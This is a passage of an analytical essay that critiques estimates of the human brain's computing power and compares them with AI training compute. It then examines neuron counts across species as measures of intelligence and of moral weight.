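In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle scaled by the number of neurons and estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. His range is wide because he allowed for 10¹⁰ to 10¹² neurons in the brain. Better cell counts have since removed most of that uncertainty.

Newer models of the retina need far more computing power than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith describes two artificial networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. One, trained on salamander cells, reached a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. The other, trained on primate cells, captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. He estimates that simulating a whole human retina would take 10¹³ FLOP/s with the first network and 10¹⁴ with the second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's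 figure. The table shows the whole-brain estimate from each starting point and how much of each total would belong to the cerebellum.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the newer models | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 80% |
| Mass | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ | 10% |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶–4 × 10¹⁷ | roughly 10–20% |
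| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10²⁰ | 2.5–9% |

Even the weight of the retina is uncertain. Moravec used 0.02 grams for the layers that process images, while another researcher put the retina at 0.4 grams. Choosing one figure over the other changes the result by a factor of 20, which is more than leaving out the cerebellum would, however its share is measured.

The newer models also perform a harder task than Moravec's, because they predict individual spikes rather than detect edges. Most of their computation happens in a first layer that many ganglion cells could share, so the total for a whole retina is a guess. Carlsmith gives these results little weight, which seems right. We don't know whether a gram of association cortex does as much computing as a gram of retina, or ten thousand times as much.

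### Estimates from other regions

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared estimates of the whole brain's computing power based on three of its parts. He repeated Moravec's calculation from the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The engineer Lloyd Watts had estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions of auditory cortex responsible have at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000, which also gave 10¹⁴. A simulation at the University of Texas used about 10⁸ calculations per second to reproduce the function of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted a higher figure of 10¹⁶.

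He took the agreement between the three as support for the method. But the figures for hearing and the cerebellum both assume that computing is proportional to the number of neurons, and they agree much less well without that assumption. The auditory cortex probably resembles the rest of the cortex more than it resembles the cerebellum. If Watts's figure applies only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons, the total falls to about 2 × 10¹³. (Much of the work of comparing when a sound reaches each ear also happens in the brainstem, which makes the auditory cortex's share of neurons an odd basis.)

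Starting from the cerebellum has the opposite effect. The middle estimate of 10 trillion cerebellar synapses is about 150 per neuron, while the average cortical neuron has between 6,000 and 25,000. If the simulated patch had the usual mix of cells and computing scales with the number of synapses, the cerebellum would need 7 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and the cerebellum and cortex together would need between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶. That is at least 400 times the adjusted figure from hearing. Even if the estimates from Kurzweil's three regions had agreed perfectly, they would have been weak evidence about the parts that matter most for reasoning, because none of those regions belongs to association cortex.

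In a 2015 blog post estimating the brain's computing power, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, and that the cortex uses the results to carry out almost all of the important functions. He bases this on the Purkinje cells, which he says have about 100,000 synapses each. But he also says the average cerebellar neuron has 25,000 synapses. If the cerebellum has three-quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons, it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses, which is 160 times his own total of 10¹³ for the whole brain. His average is so high because it ignores the granule cells, which vastly outnumber the Purkinje cells and have about four inputs each.

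Dettmers also puts the average firing rate at about 200 spikes per second. With his figure for synapses per neuron, this gives 3 × 10¹⁷ synaptic events per second in the cerebellum. Assuming 10 trillion synapses and one spike per second instead gives 10¹³, which is 30,000 times lower. Dettmers argues that recent discoveries raise estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude, and that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. The cerebellum is weak evidence for his argument, but his point about dendrites is harder to dismiss.

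### One neuron as a model for all

Dendrites can produce their own small spikes, so a neuron may do more than add up its inputs. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one large cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

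This estimate also treats unlike neurons as alike. The modelled neuron has more than a thousand inputs, but most of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons are granule cells, which have far fewer. Applying the figure only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons lowers the total to 3 × 10²⁰, still 300,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Whether a cortical neuron really requires so much computing therefore matters more than which neurons are counted.

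The size of a network that predicts a neuron's output may overstate how much computing the neuron does. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably make the same predictions. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Predicting a system can also take more computing than the system itself performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

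He also describes an argument that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Suppose a simple model of a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. A more realistic model might divide the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, and combine the results at the cell body. That takes 1,120 operations, only slightly more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more such steps than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. However, this limit depends on the model updating all its inputs at every time step. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives but has to update the branches every millisecond, the branches could increase the number of operations by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

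### Choosing a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked how detailed a simulation of the brain would have to be. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, reports their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop found most plausible. The estimate is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the simulation includes the electrical behaviour of the cells' membranes, and 10²⁵ if it also includes concentrations of chemicals.

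These figures are for emulating a brain, while Carlsmith estimates only what would be enough to perform the same tasks. An emulation is meant to reproduce how a brain works, so leaving out a chemical process is risky even if the process seems unimportant. Even the two simplest levels differ by a factor of 10,000, which is too large for any choice of regions to offset.

Carlsmith himself used four methods:

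- The mechanistic method counts synapses and spikes, and gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can roughly imitate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scales up.
- The limit method asks how much computing the brain's energy supply would allow.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain. He discusses it only briefly.

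The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If the brain uses 25 watts, the figure Merkle gives, it can erase at most about 8 × 10²¹ bits per second. This gives a limit on FLOP/s only if we assume that whatever the brain does in place of one floating-point operation erases at least one bit. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at below 10%. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't require any region to be typical, because the power figure covers every cell.

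The mechanistic method treats every synapse as an average one, and synapses may also be the wrong level at which to count computation. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the method to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. If the brain similarly uses many neurons to represent one quantity, counting synapses will overstate the computing power a machine needs to match it. Recordings give some support for this, since activity in local networks of thousands of neurons tends to vary along only about ten independent dimensions.

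### Carlsmith's case for leaving glia out

Carlsmith's range includes no separate allowance for glia. He asked whether adding them would make much difference, and looked at their speed, spatial precision, number and energy use.

Glia are more spatially precise than researchers once expected, because astrocytes can respond to activity at a single synapse. Some astrocytes respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons, but many of their calcium signals take seconds. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's view that a simulation could therefore update glia less often than neurons.

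Carlsmith reasons that the brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, so if an average glial cell took as much computing as an average neuron, counting glia would less than double the total. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that including glia would change the estimate by a factor of two, which is small compared with the other likely errors. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist he interviewed, doesn't think glia are important for computing at all.

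Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. By their figures, neurons account for 96% of energy use in the cortex's grey matter and 68% in its white matter. With 1.5 non-neuronal cells per neuron, the neurons' share of energy use in grey matter is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × 0.03), or 96%. The researchers assumed that a given type of cell uses about the same energy in grey matter as in white matter, which may not be true.

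Lennie's energy budget for the cortex, another of Carlsmith's sources, suggests a higher figure. The budget, which is also the source of the low average firing rate, assigns 10% of the energy to maintaining the resting voltage of glia. With the same ratio of cells, this means each non-neuronal cell uses about 7% as much energy as a neuron.

Carlsmith argues that if glia did most of the brain's information processing on so little energy, it would have been more efficient for the brain to have more glia than neurons. This is a good argument against glia being the main processors. It doesn't show that they do little processing, because at the physical limit on computing, a twentieth of the brain's energy would be enough to erase about 4 × 10²⁰ bits per second. That is hundreds of thousands of times the number of operations per second in Carlsmith's central estimate.

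### Does the evidence since 2020 change this?

Carlsmith already knew that astrocytes in zebrafish add up failed attempts to swim when he rated the evidence that glia matter for the brain's tasks as moderate. Later experiments have strengthened that evidence by finding that astrocytes release ATP naturally in fish and help mice to stabilise and express memories. But those experiments don't measure how much computing glia would add, which depends on how many separate signals a model of an astrocyte would need.

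If each astrocyte acts mainly as a unit, simulating them all takes very little computing power. The proportions found in the neocortex suggest that the brain has about 10 billion astrocytes. A model that tracks 100 quantities in each astrocyte and updates each quantity once a second, using ten operations per update, would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1% of 10¹⁵. Most of the behavioural evidence fits a model like this. For example, the zebrafish signal spreads through the whole hindbrain, and the change that makes mouse astrocytes more sensitive after learning takes about a day to peak.

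The estimate of computing power is much higher if an astrocyte treats each synapse separately. Estimates of the number of synapses that one astrocyte contacts range from 100,000 to 2 million, but these are hard to reconcile with cell counts. The neocortex has about 5 to 8 billion astrocytes, and the cortex has 100 to 400 trillion synapses. If each synapse has one astrocyte, the average astrocyte can contact only about 13,000 to 80,000 synapses. Multiplying 10 billion astrocytes by a million contacts would therefore count the same synapses many times. Counting one contact per synapse is safer and gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ contacts in the whole brain.

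At this level, astrocytes could add many events to the count even though they signal slowly. A calcium signal that takes a second is about a thousand times slower than a spike, but the usual formula counts how often events happen, regardless of how long they last. The average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, so a model that updated every astrocyte contact once a second would process at least as many astrocyte events as spikes at synapses.

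A third possibility comes from the theory that astrocytes store memories in the couplings between their branches. In the theory's full form, one astrocyte could need a trillion couplings. Updating all of them once a second in 10 billion astrocytes would take at least 10²² operations per second, more than the number of bits the brain's energy supply would allow it to erase in that time. If each contact affected only ten others, the total would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is no longer negligible. But no experiment has yet shown that learning changes these couplings. Carlsmith's conclusion still looks reasonable, although it depends more on astrocytes having few independent signals than on their being slow or using little energy.

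### Recalculating the estimate

The next table starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and makes one change at a time. Removing half the cortex approximates removing the roughly 45% that serves the senses and movement. The rows for synapses cover only the cortex and cerebellum. The figures for astrocytes are based on one contact per synapse and the assumption that an update takes as much computation as a spike arriving at a synapse.

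| Change | Multiply by | Result (FLOP/s) | Size in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cerebellum, if cost follows neurons | 0.2 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 |
| Remove the cerebellum, if cost follows synapses | 0.91–0.98 | 9.1–9.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.01–0.04 |
| Remove half the cortex, if cost follows neurons | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.04 |
| Remove half the cortex, if cost follows synapses | about 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 |
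| Add 54–68 billion glia at a neuron's average cost | 1.6–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2–0.3 |
| Add all non-neuronal cells at 3% of a neuron's cost | 1.03 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | 0.01 |
| Add every astrocyte contact, updated every 10 seconds | 1.1–2 | 1.1–2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04–0.3 |
| Add every astrocyte contact, updated every second | 2–11 | 2 × 10¹⁵–1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.3–1 |
| **Carlsmith's range, from bottom to top** | **0.01–100** | **10¹³–10¹⁷** | **4** |

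The size of each deduction depends on whether computing power scales with the number of neurons or the number of synapses. If it scales with neurons, removing the cerebellum lowers the estimate most, and removing half the cortex barely changes it. The reverse is true if it scales with synapses. Counting only the 9 billion neurons of association cortex would divide a neuron-based estimate by ten, which matches Shiller's suggestion that a whole-brain figure may be ten times too high, but it would only halve a synapse-based estimate.

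Counting synapses is usually better than counting neurons, because most of the arithmetic in these models happens when spikes arrive at synapses. But Carlsmith estimates the computing that determines whether a neuron fires per neuron. His middle figure of 10,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, most of it in the cerebellum. A granule cell with four inputs probably needs a simpler model than a cortical neuron with thousands, so a flat rate per neuron overstates the cerebellum's share of the computing power.

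The synapse counts are uncertain too. AI Impacts estimates that the whole brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses by dividing 140 trillion, its figure for the neocortex, by the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (80%) or energy use (44%). On these figures, up to 56% of synapses could lie outside the neocortex, far more than estimates for the cerebellum based on counts of Purkinje and granule cells. Removing half the cortex would then multiply the whole-brain estimate by 0.6 to 0.8 instead of 0.5.

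The astrocyte row with an update every second makes the largest change in the table and could use up one of the four powers of ten. It is also the least certain, since it assumes that every contact carries its own useful signal. Dropping the sensory and motor cortex and adding astrocytes would partly cancel each other out. By contrast, the number of operations per spike alone contributes two powers of ten, and the disagreement about dendrites could add several more.

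Carlsmith considered leaving out the cerebellum but decided against it, because it has only a small share of the brain's mass and energy, and because some of the tasks his estimate has to cover, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, may depend heavily on it. In one study of children who lost a hemisphere to surgery, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients. That suggests some tasks don't need the whole brain, but he expects that others would. His objection to leaving out parts of the brain has less force for someone interested only in reasoning, though a correction of two to ten times is still small compared with the range of estimates.

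### Synapses and parameters

Another common method compares the number of synapses in the brain with the number of parameters in an artificial network. Beren, who writes a blog on machine learning and the brain, does this region by region. He assumes 1,000 synapses for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or 16 trillion. He estimates only 0.5 to 1 trillion for the cerebellum, despite its many neurons, and 10 to 30 trillion for the whole brain. These totals are low, since other estimates put the cortex alone at 100 trillion or more.

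He then compares particular functions with artificial networks that were current in 2022:

| Function | Synapses, by Beren's estimate | Parameters in an artificial network | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 400–700 billion | 540 billion (PaLM, a language model) | about 1 |
| Hearing | 700 billion–1 trillion | 1.2 billion (Whisper, which transcribes speech) | about 600–800 |
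| Vision | 3–5 trillion | 100 million–12 billion (image models) | about 250–50,000 |

The close match for language led Beren to suggest that synapses and parameters might be roughly equivalent. The other rows are evidence against a fixed ratio between them. He suggests that the artificial designs in those rows may be more efficient than the brain, or that the brain may be solving harder problems. Hearing, for example, involves much more than turning speech into text. Both explanations are plausible, but either would also make the match for language less meaningful.

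The language figure includes only Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which he estimates at about 6% of the cortex. But 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is nearly a billion, more than the 400 to 700 million he uses. The figure also leaves out the other regions that people draw on for memory and knowledge when they talk, while a language model has to store all of its knowledge in its parameters.

Comparing a model's parameter count with the brain's synapse count also leaves out how often each connection is used and whether it keeps changing. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in about two operations for every token the model reads or writes, so a model with 540 billion parameters that writes ten tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s. A synapse is idle until a spike arrives. Synapses can keep changing throughout a person's life, whereas a model's parameters normally stay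 fixed once training ends.

### Running a mind and training one

A figure in FLOP/s describes the computing power needed to run a system. Training is measured in total operations, or FLOP, and can take far more computation than a single use of the trained system. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many.

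For a person, the nearest equivalent of training is growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

**lifetime computing ≈ 10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP**

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 500 times as much computing as a brain does in 30 years, using Carlsmith's central estimate. The ratio is 5 at the top of Carlsmith's range and 50,000 at the bottom. Counting only half the brain's synapses would raise the central ratio from 500 to 1,000.

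People learn from far less text than large language models do, but this doesn't show that they learn hundreds of times more efficiently overall. Beren calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. The comparison is less clear for vision. He puts a lifetime of seeing at 2.5 billion images, but 60 images per second for 80 years comes to about 150 billion.

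Evolution has also shaped a newborn's brain layout, learning rules and drives, and the lifetime figure excludes the computing it would take to reproduce that process. A trained model, however, can be copied as often as a company likes. Moravec foresaw this in 1998, when he suggested that large computers at a factory would do the learning once and pass the results to many smaller robots. Each person has to learn separately, so dividing the computing used in training among millions of users would make the machine's figure look much smaller by comparison.

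We can't predict when machines will match a brain's abilities from when they match its estimated computing power. In the 1980s, Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100 costing about that much performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This matched Moravec's later estimate for the whole brain, but no program running on a V100 could do everything a person could. Running the right software may take no more computing power than that, but producing it took larger machines and enormous amounts of data.

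The comparisons are more useful for ruling out a shortage of raw computing power as the reason the largest computers don't match the brain. If 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already had enough in 2020, when it performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Large errors in the estimates also matter little to someone who expects computing power to keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil calculated that if his estimate were a thousand times too low, it would delay his forecast by only about eight years. At that rate, a factor of five for the cerebellum would change the forecast by less than two years.

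The same errors make the answer almost useless for other purposes, such as estimating how many artificial minds a stock of chips could run. At low precision, one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is enough raw speed for 400 minds if each needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, but a mind that needs 10¹⁷ would take 25 chips. Memory could reduce the number of minds further. At Moravec's allowance of one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would need 100 terabytes, more than a thousand times what an H100 holds.

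## Neuron counts, intelligence and moral weight across species

Comparing species can help check which neurons are linked to intelligence, because the proportion of neurons in each brain region varies between species. Some people also use neuron counts to judge how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's.

### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues got their figure of 257 billion neurons from one adult male African elephant. They cut the right half of its brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells with the fractionator and doubled the result. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, did much the same with half the brain of one male whale.

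| | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg | 2.7 kg |
| All neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion | 57 billion |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion | 54 billion |
| Cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.09 billion |
| Cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron | 4 | 45 | 17 |

An elephant's cortex has more than twice the mass of a human's but about a third of the neurons. That puts elephants a little below the great apes, which have roughly 6 to 9 billion cortical neurons, and well above macaques, which have under 2 billion. This ranking by neuron count roughly matches what the animals can do. For example, elephants and great apes can both cooperate to get food and recognise themselves in mirrors.

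Ranking species by cortical synapses instead of neurons might give a different order. An elephant has about 1,430 grams of cortical grey matter and a human about 630. If synapses were equally dense in both species, the elephant's cortex would have more than twice as many. Synapse counts work best for estimating computing power, but they may be worse than neuron counts at ranking species, unless elephant synapses turn out to be much sparser.

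Nobody knows why elephants have so many cerebellar neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in almost any way. Elephants' low-frequency calls may also explain the number, and minke whales also make low-frequency sounds. But small echolocating bats, which depend on sound even more, have the usual ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons.

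The whale count contradicts a 2007 study in which Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that minke whales have 12.8 billion neurons in the neocortex, four times as many as the newer count. Similar studies gave 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, which would mean that some whales have over twice as many cortical neurons as people.

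Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the earlier study's high estimates to thin sampling, because it counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Thin sampling makes an estimate imprecise, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were so high in several species. Stereologists have also counted only a few hundred neurons in human brains, and their estimated totals are much closer to the fractionator's. The team also notes that the two methods agree on the number of non-neuronal cells in the whale's cortex. This is weak evidence that the fractionator identified neurons correctly, because if its antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have made up only 7% of the cells it classed as non-neuronal.

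The best reason to prefer the lower count is that the team's earlier work on hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives, predicted it. A typical non-primate cortex of that mass would have 3.4 billion neurons. The team kept the other half of the whale's brain for microscopy, so a stereological count of that half could help show which count is right.

### Crows and parrots

Birds' nearest equivalent to the layered cortex of mammals is the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. According to *Bird brains*, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and that a larger share of them is in the forebrain. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has around 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, while a rhesus monkey's weighs 93 grams and has 1.7 billion in the cortex.

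Small brains can support abilities that once seemed to need large ones. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal still has to go round to the end instead of bumping into the side. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* describes a comparison of 36 species, mostly mammals, in which those with the largest brains did best. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* later reported that three members of the crow family matched great apes.

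Neuron counts explain the crows' success better than brain size does, but they don't explain the parrots' poor performance. Parrots have at least as many neurons in the pallium as crows, yet the four species tested did markedly worse. Either the number of neurons doesn't determine this kind of self-control, or the cylinder task measures it badly, in which case the crows' success is also weaker evidence that neuron counts matter.

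### Correcting for body size

Before researchers could count neurons easily, they often compared species by encephalization quotient (EQ), which the psychologist Harry Jerison popularised in 1973:

**EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for the animal's body mass**

In Jerison's version, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times the body mass in grams raised to the power of ⅔. A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so a brain of 1,350 grams gives an EQ of 7. For a 5-tonne elephant, the expected mass is about 3,500 grams, so a brain of 4,600 grams gives an EQ of 1.3.

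The reasoning behind EQ resembles the case for subtracting sensory, motor and regulatory neurons from the human total. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that larger bodies require more sensory and motor tissue, so relative brain size is meant to measure the brain tissue an animal has beyond that requirement.

But heavy bodies don't seem to need many more neurons for their upkeep. An elephant has about as many neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum as a person, who weighs a seventieth as much. The minke whale has only an eighth as many as a person, though it averages nearly 7 tonnes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that whales need so few because they have no limbs. If that is right, and so is the explanation for the elephant's cerebellum, the number of neurons a body needs depends more on how hard it is to control than on how much it weighs.

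EQ also ranks some animals implausibly. An elephant's EQ is about the same as a camel's or a squirrel's, and capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas, although great apes generally solve problems more flexibly.

*Indices of comparative cognition* compared EQ with other measures as predictors of reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two choices brings a reward and must adapt when the experimenter switches them. The number of cortical neurons accounted for 66% of the variation in performance between species, EQ for 42%, and braincase volume for 30%. The reported p-values imply that the neuron figure came from only nine species and the others from eleven, because there were no neuron counts for the two birds. With nine species, the 95% confidence interval for the neuron figure runs from about 10% to 92%, so the comparison can't show that neuron number is the better predictor.

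Other comparisons give mixed results. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* cites studies in which absolute brain size predicted primates' performance much better than EQ did. In carnivores, brain size relative to body mass predicted which species could open a puzzle box, though species with larger brains also tended to do better. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that EQ might work better outside primates. It also found that body size predicted primates' scores better than brain size did, which probably reflects the quality of the scores more than any benefit of a large body.

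Body mass is a problem for neuron counts as well. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that the number of neurons rises with body mass in both birds and mammals. So a large animal may have many neurons without being especially clever. Their paper is part of a dispute over Herculano-Houzel's 2023 proposal that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had primate-like intelligence, which was based on neuron numbers estimated from the shape of its skull. Caspar and colleagues also cite small-brained fish that match primates on some tasks.

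Cortical neuron number is probably the best single measure for comparing mammals, and it works far better for elephants and crows than brain size or EQ. It is still rough, because equal numbers of neurons needn't give equal abilities. A minke whale's cortical neurons, for example, have fewer spines and branch less than a giraffe's.

### Why cortex and cerebellum are hard to separate

In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) compared 41 mammals, from shrews to humans. Species with more neurons in the cortex also had more in the cerebellum, with an average of about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. Humans fit this pattern. The known exceptions are the elephant, the minke whale and the brown bear, which has 37 cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron.

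We would expect this pattern if the cortex and cerebellum work together, with each addition to the cortex needing a matching addition to the cerebellum. But the pattern doesn't show what the cerebellum contributes. It could help the cortex to think, or it could correct the more complicated movements that a larger cortex might produce. The neuron counts could also rise together because shared controls regulate the growth of both structures.

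In most mammals, the numbers of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum rise together, which also limits what species comparisons can tell us about the cortex. The evidence linking cortical neurons to intelligence in these species would support a link to cerebellar neurons nearly as well.

The exceptions are therefore the most useful cases. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that only the usual four cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron take part in cognition and that any extra ones serve sensing and movement, which would explain why elephants aren't more intelligent than people. In the elephant, about 22 billion cerebellar neurons would then work with the cortex, and nearly 230 billion would serve other tasks. The proposal is plausible, but the ratio alone isn't enough to test it.

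Parrots are exceptions in the other direction. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that they have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. A parrot with as many pallial neurons as a monkey has cortical ones would have about a sixth as many cerebellar neurons as the monkey. Parrots use tools and solve difficult problems, so complex thought doesn't seem to require the mammalian ratio, at least in birds.

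### Brain volume and test scores in people

In humans, researchers usually compare intelligence with brain volume, because they can't count a living person's neurons. The first study to use MRI scans found a correlation of 0.51, but most later studies found much weaker ones.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people. The correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.24, the same as in Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis. Two other meta-analyses had reported 0.33 and 0.31, and according to the second, good intelligence tests would show about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues then repeated their analysis with many different rules for selecting and combining studies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three-quarters of the reasonable versions gave 0.26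 or less. Selective publication seems to have inflated the estimates somewhat.

A single large sample avoids the problem of combining unlike studies. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276, close to Pietschnig's figure, among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a British health study.

A correlation of 0.24 means volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score 3.6 points (0.24 × 15) above the mean, on average. Knowing a person's brain volume reduces the typical error in guessing their score only from 15 points to 14.6.

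Volume is also a poor substitute for neuron number. Among the five women whose neurons Lent's group counted, heavier brains didn't have more neurons. Men have about 20% more neocortical neurons than women in stereological counts, but their average intelligence scores differ little or not at all. A correlation between brain volume and intelligence scores also doesn't show that extra tissue raises scores, because good nutrition or health in childhood could increase both.

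### Neuron counts as a measure of moral weight

An animal's moral weight is how much its interests count compared with a person's. Someone deciding between a charity for chickens and a charity for people needs at least a rough figure, and neuron counts appeal because researchers can measure them. The philosopher William MacAskill uses them as a rough guide in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A chicken has about 220 million neurons, so its interests would count about 1/390 as much as a person's by this measure.

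One argument for using neuron counts to measure moral weight is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. The philosopher Adam Shriver questions both steps in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), a report for Rethink Priorities. The link between neurons and intelligence is loose, and it isn't clear why intelligence should affect how bad it is to suffer, since a mathematician's toothache doesn't seem to matter more than a toddler's.

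Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasure and pain. In a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that two identical brains in the same state would have twice as much experience as one. If so, a brain with twice as many neurons might also have twice as much experience. But a large brain isn't a collection of small ones, and its extra neurons may distinguish more kinds of sensation or control more muscles without making any sensation stronger. Shriver argues that many versions of the idea conflict with what neuroscientists know about the brain. In 2010, for example, Joshua Grant and colleagues found that experienced Zen meditators had thicker cortex in some areas that respond to pain, but were less sensitive to it.

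Neuron counts might also matter because some abilities that affect welfare, such as remembering past suffering or dreading more of it, need a minimum amount of processing. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold, but not for moral weight that rises steadily with neuron count. An animal that already has enough neurons to dread something wouldn't necessarily dread it twice as much if it had twice as many.

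A defender of neuron counts can reply that a proxy only has to be right on average. Across animals whose neuron numbers differ by a factor of 100,000, a few exceptions may not matter much, and the alternatives also depend on disputed judgements about which abilities are important. Shriver partly accepts this, rejecting neuron counts as the sole measure but including them in a score alongside evidence about an animal's capacities.

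The choice of measure makes a large practical difference. In 2023, Rethink Priorities published estimates of how intense different animals' best and worst experiences can be, using several models, including one based on neuron counts. The median for chickens was about a third of the human figure, more than 100 times what neuron counts alone would give. The 90% range ran from 0.002 to 0.87 times the human figure, so the estimate doesn't rule out the much lower figure from neuron counts.

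### The cerebellum as a test case

If every neuron added equally to moral weight, a person born without a cerebellum would count for about a fifth as much as anyone else. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender could say that the proxy is only for comparing species, but elephants raise the same problem:

| Neurons counted | Elephant ÷ human | Minke whale ÷ human |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 3.0 | 0.67 |
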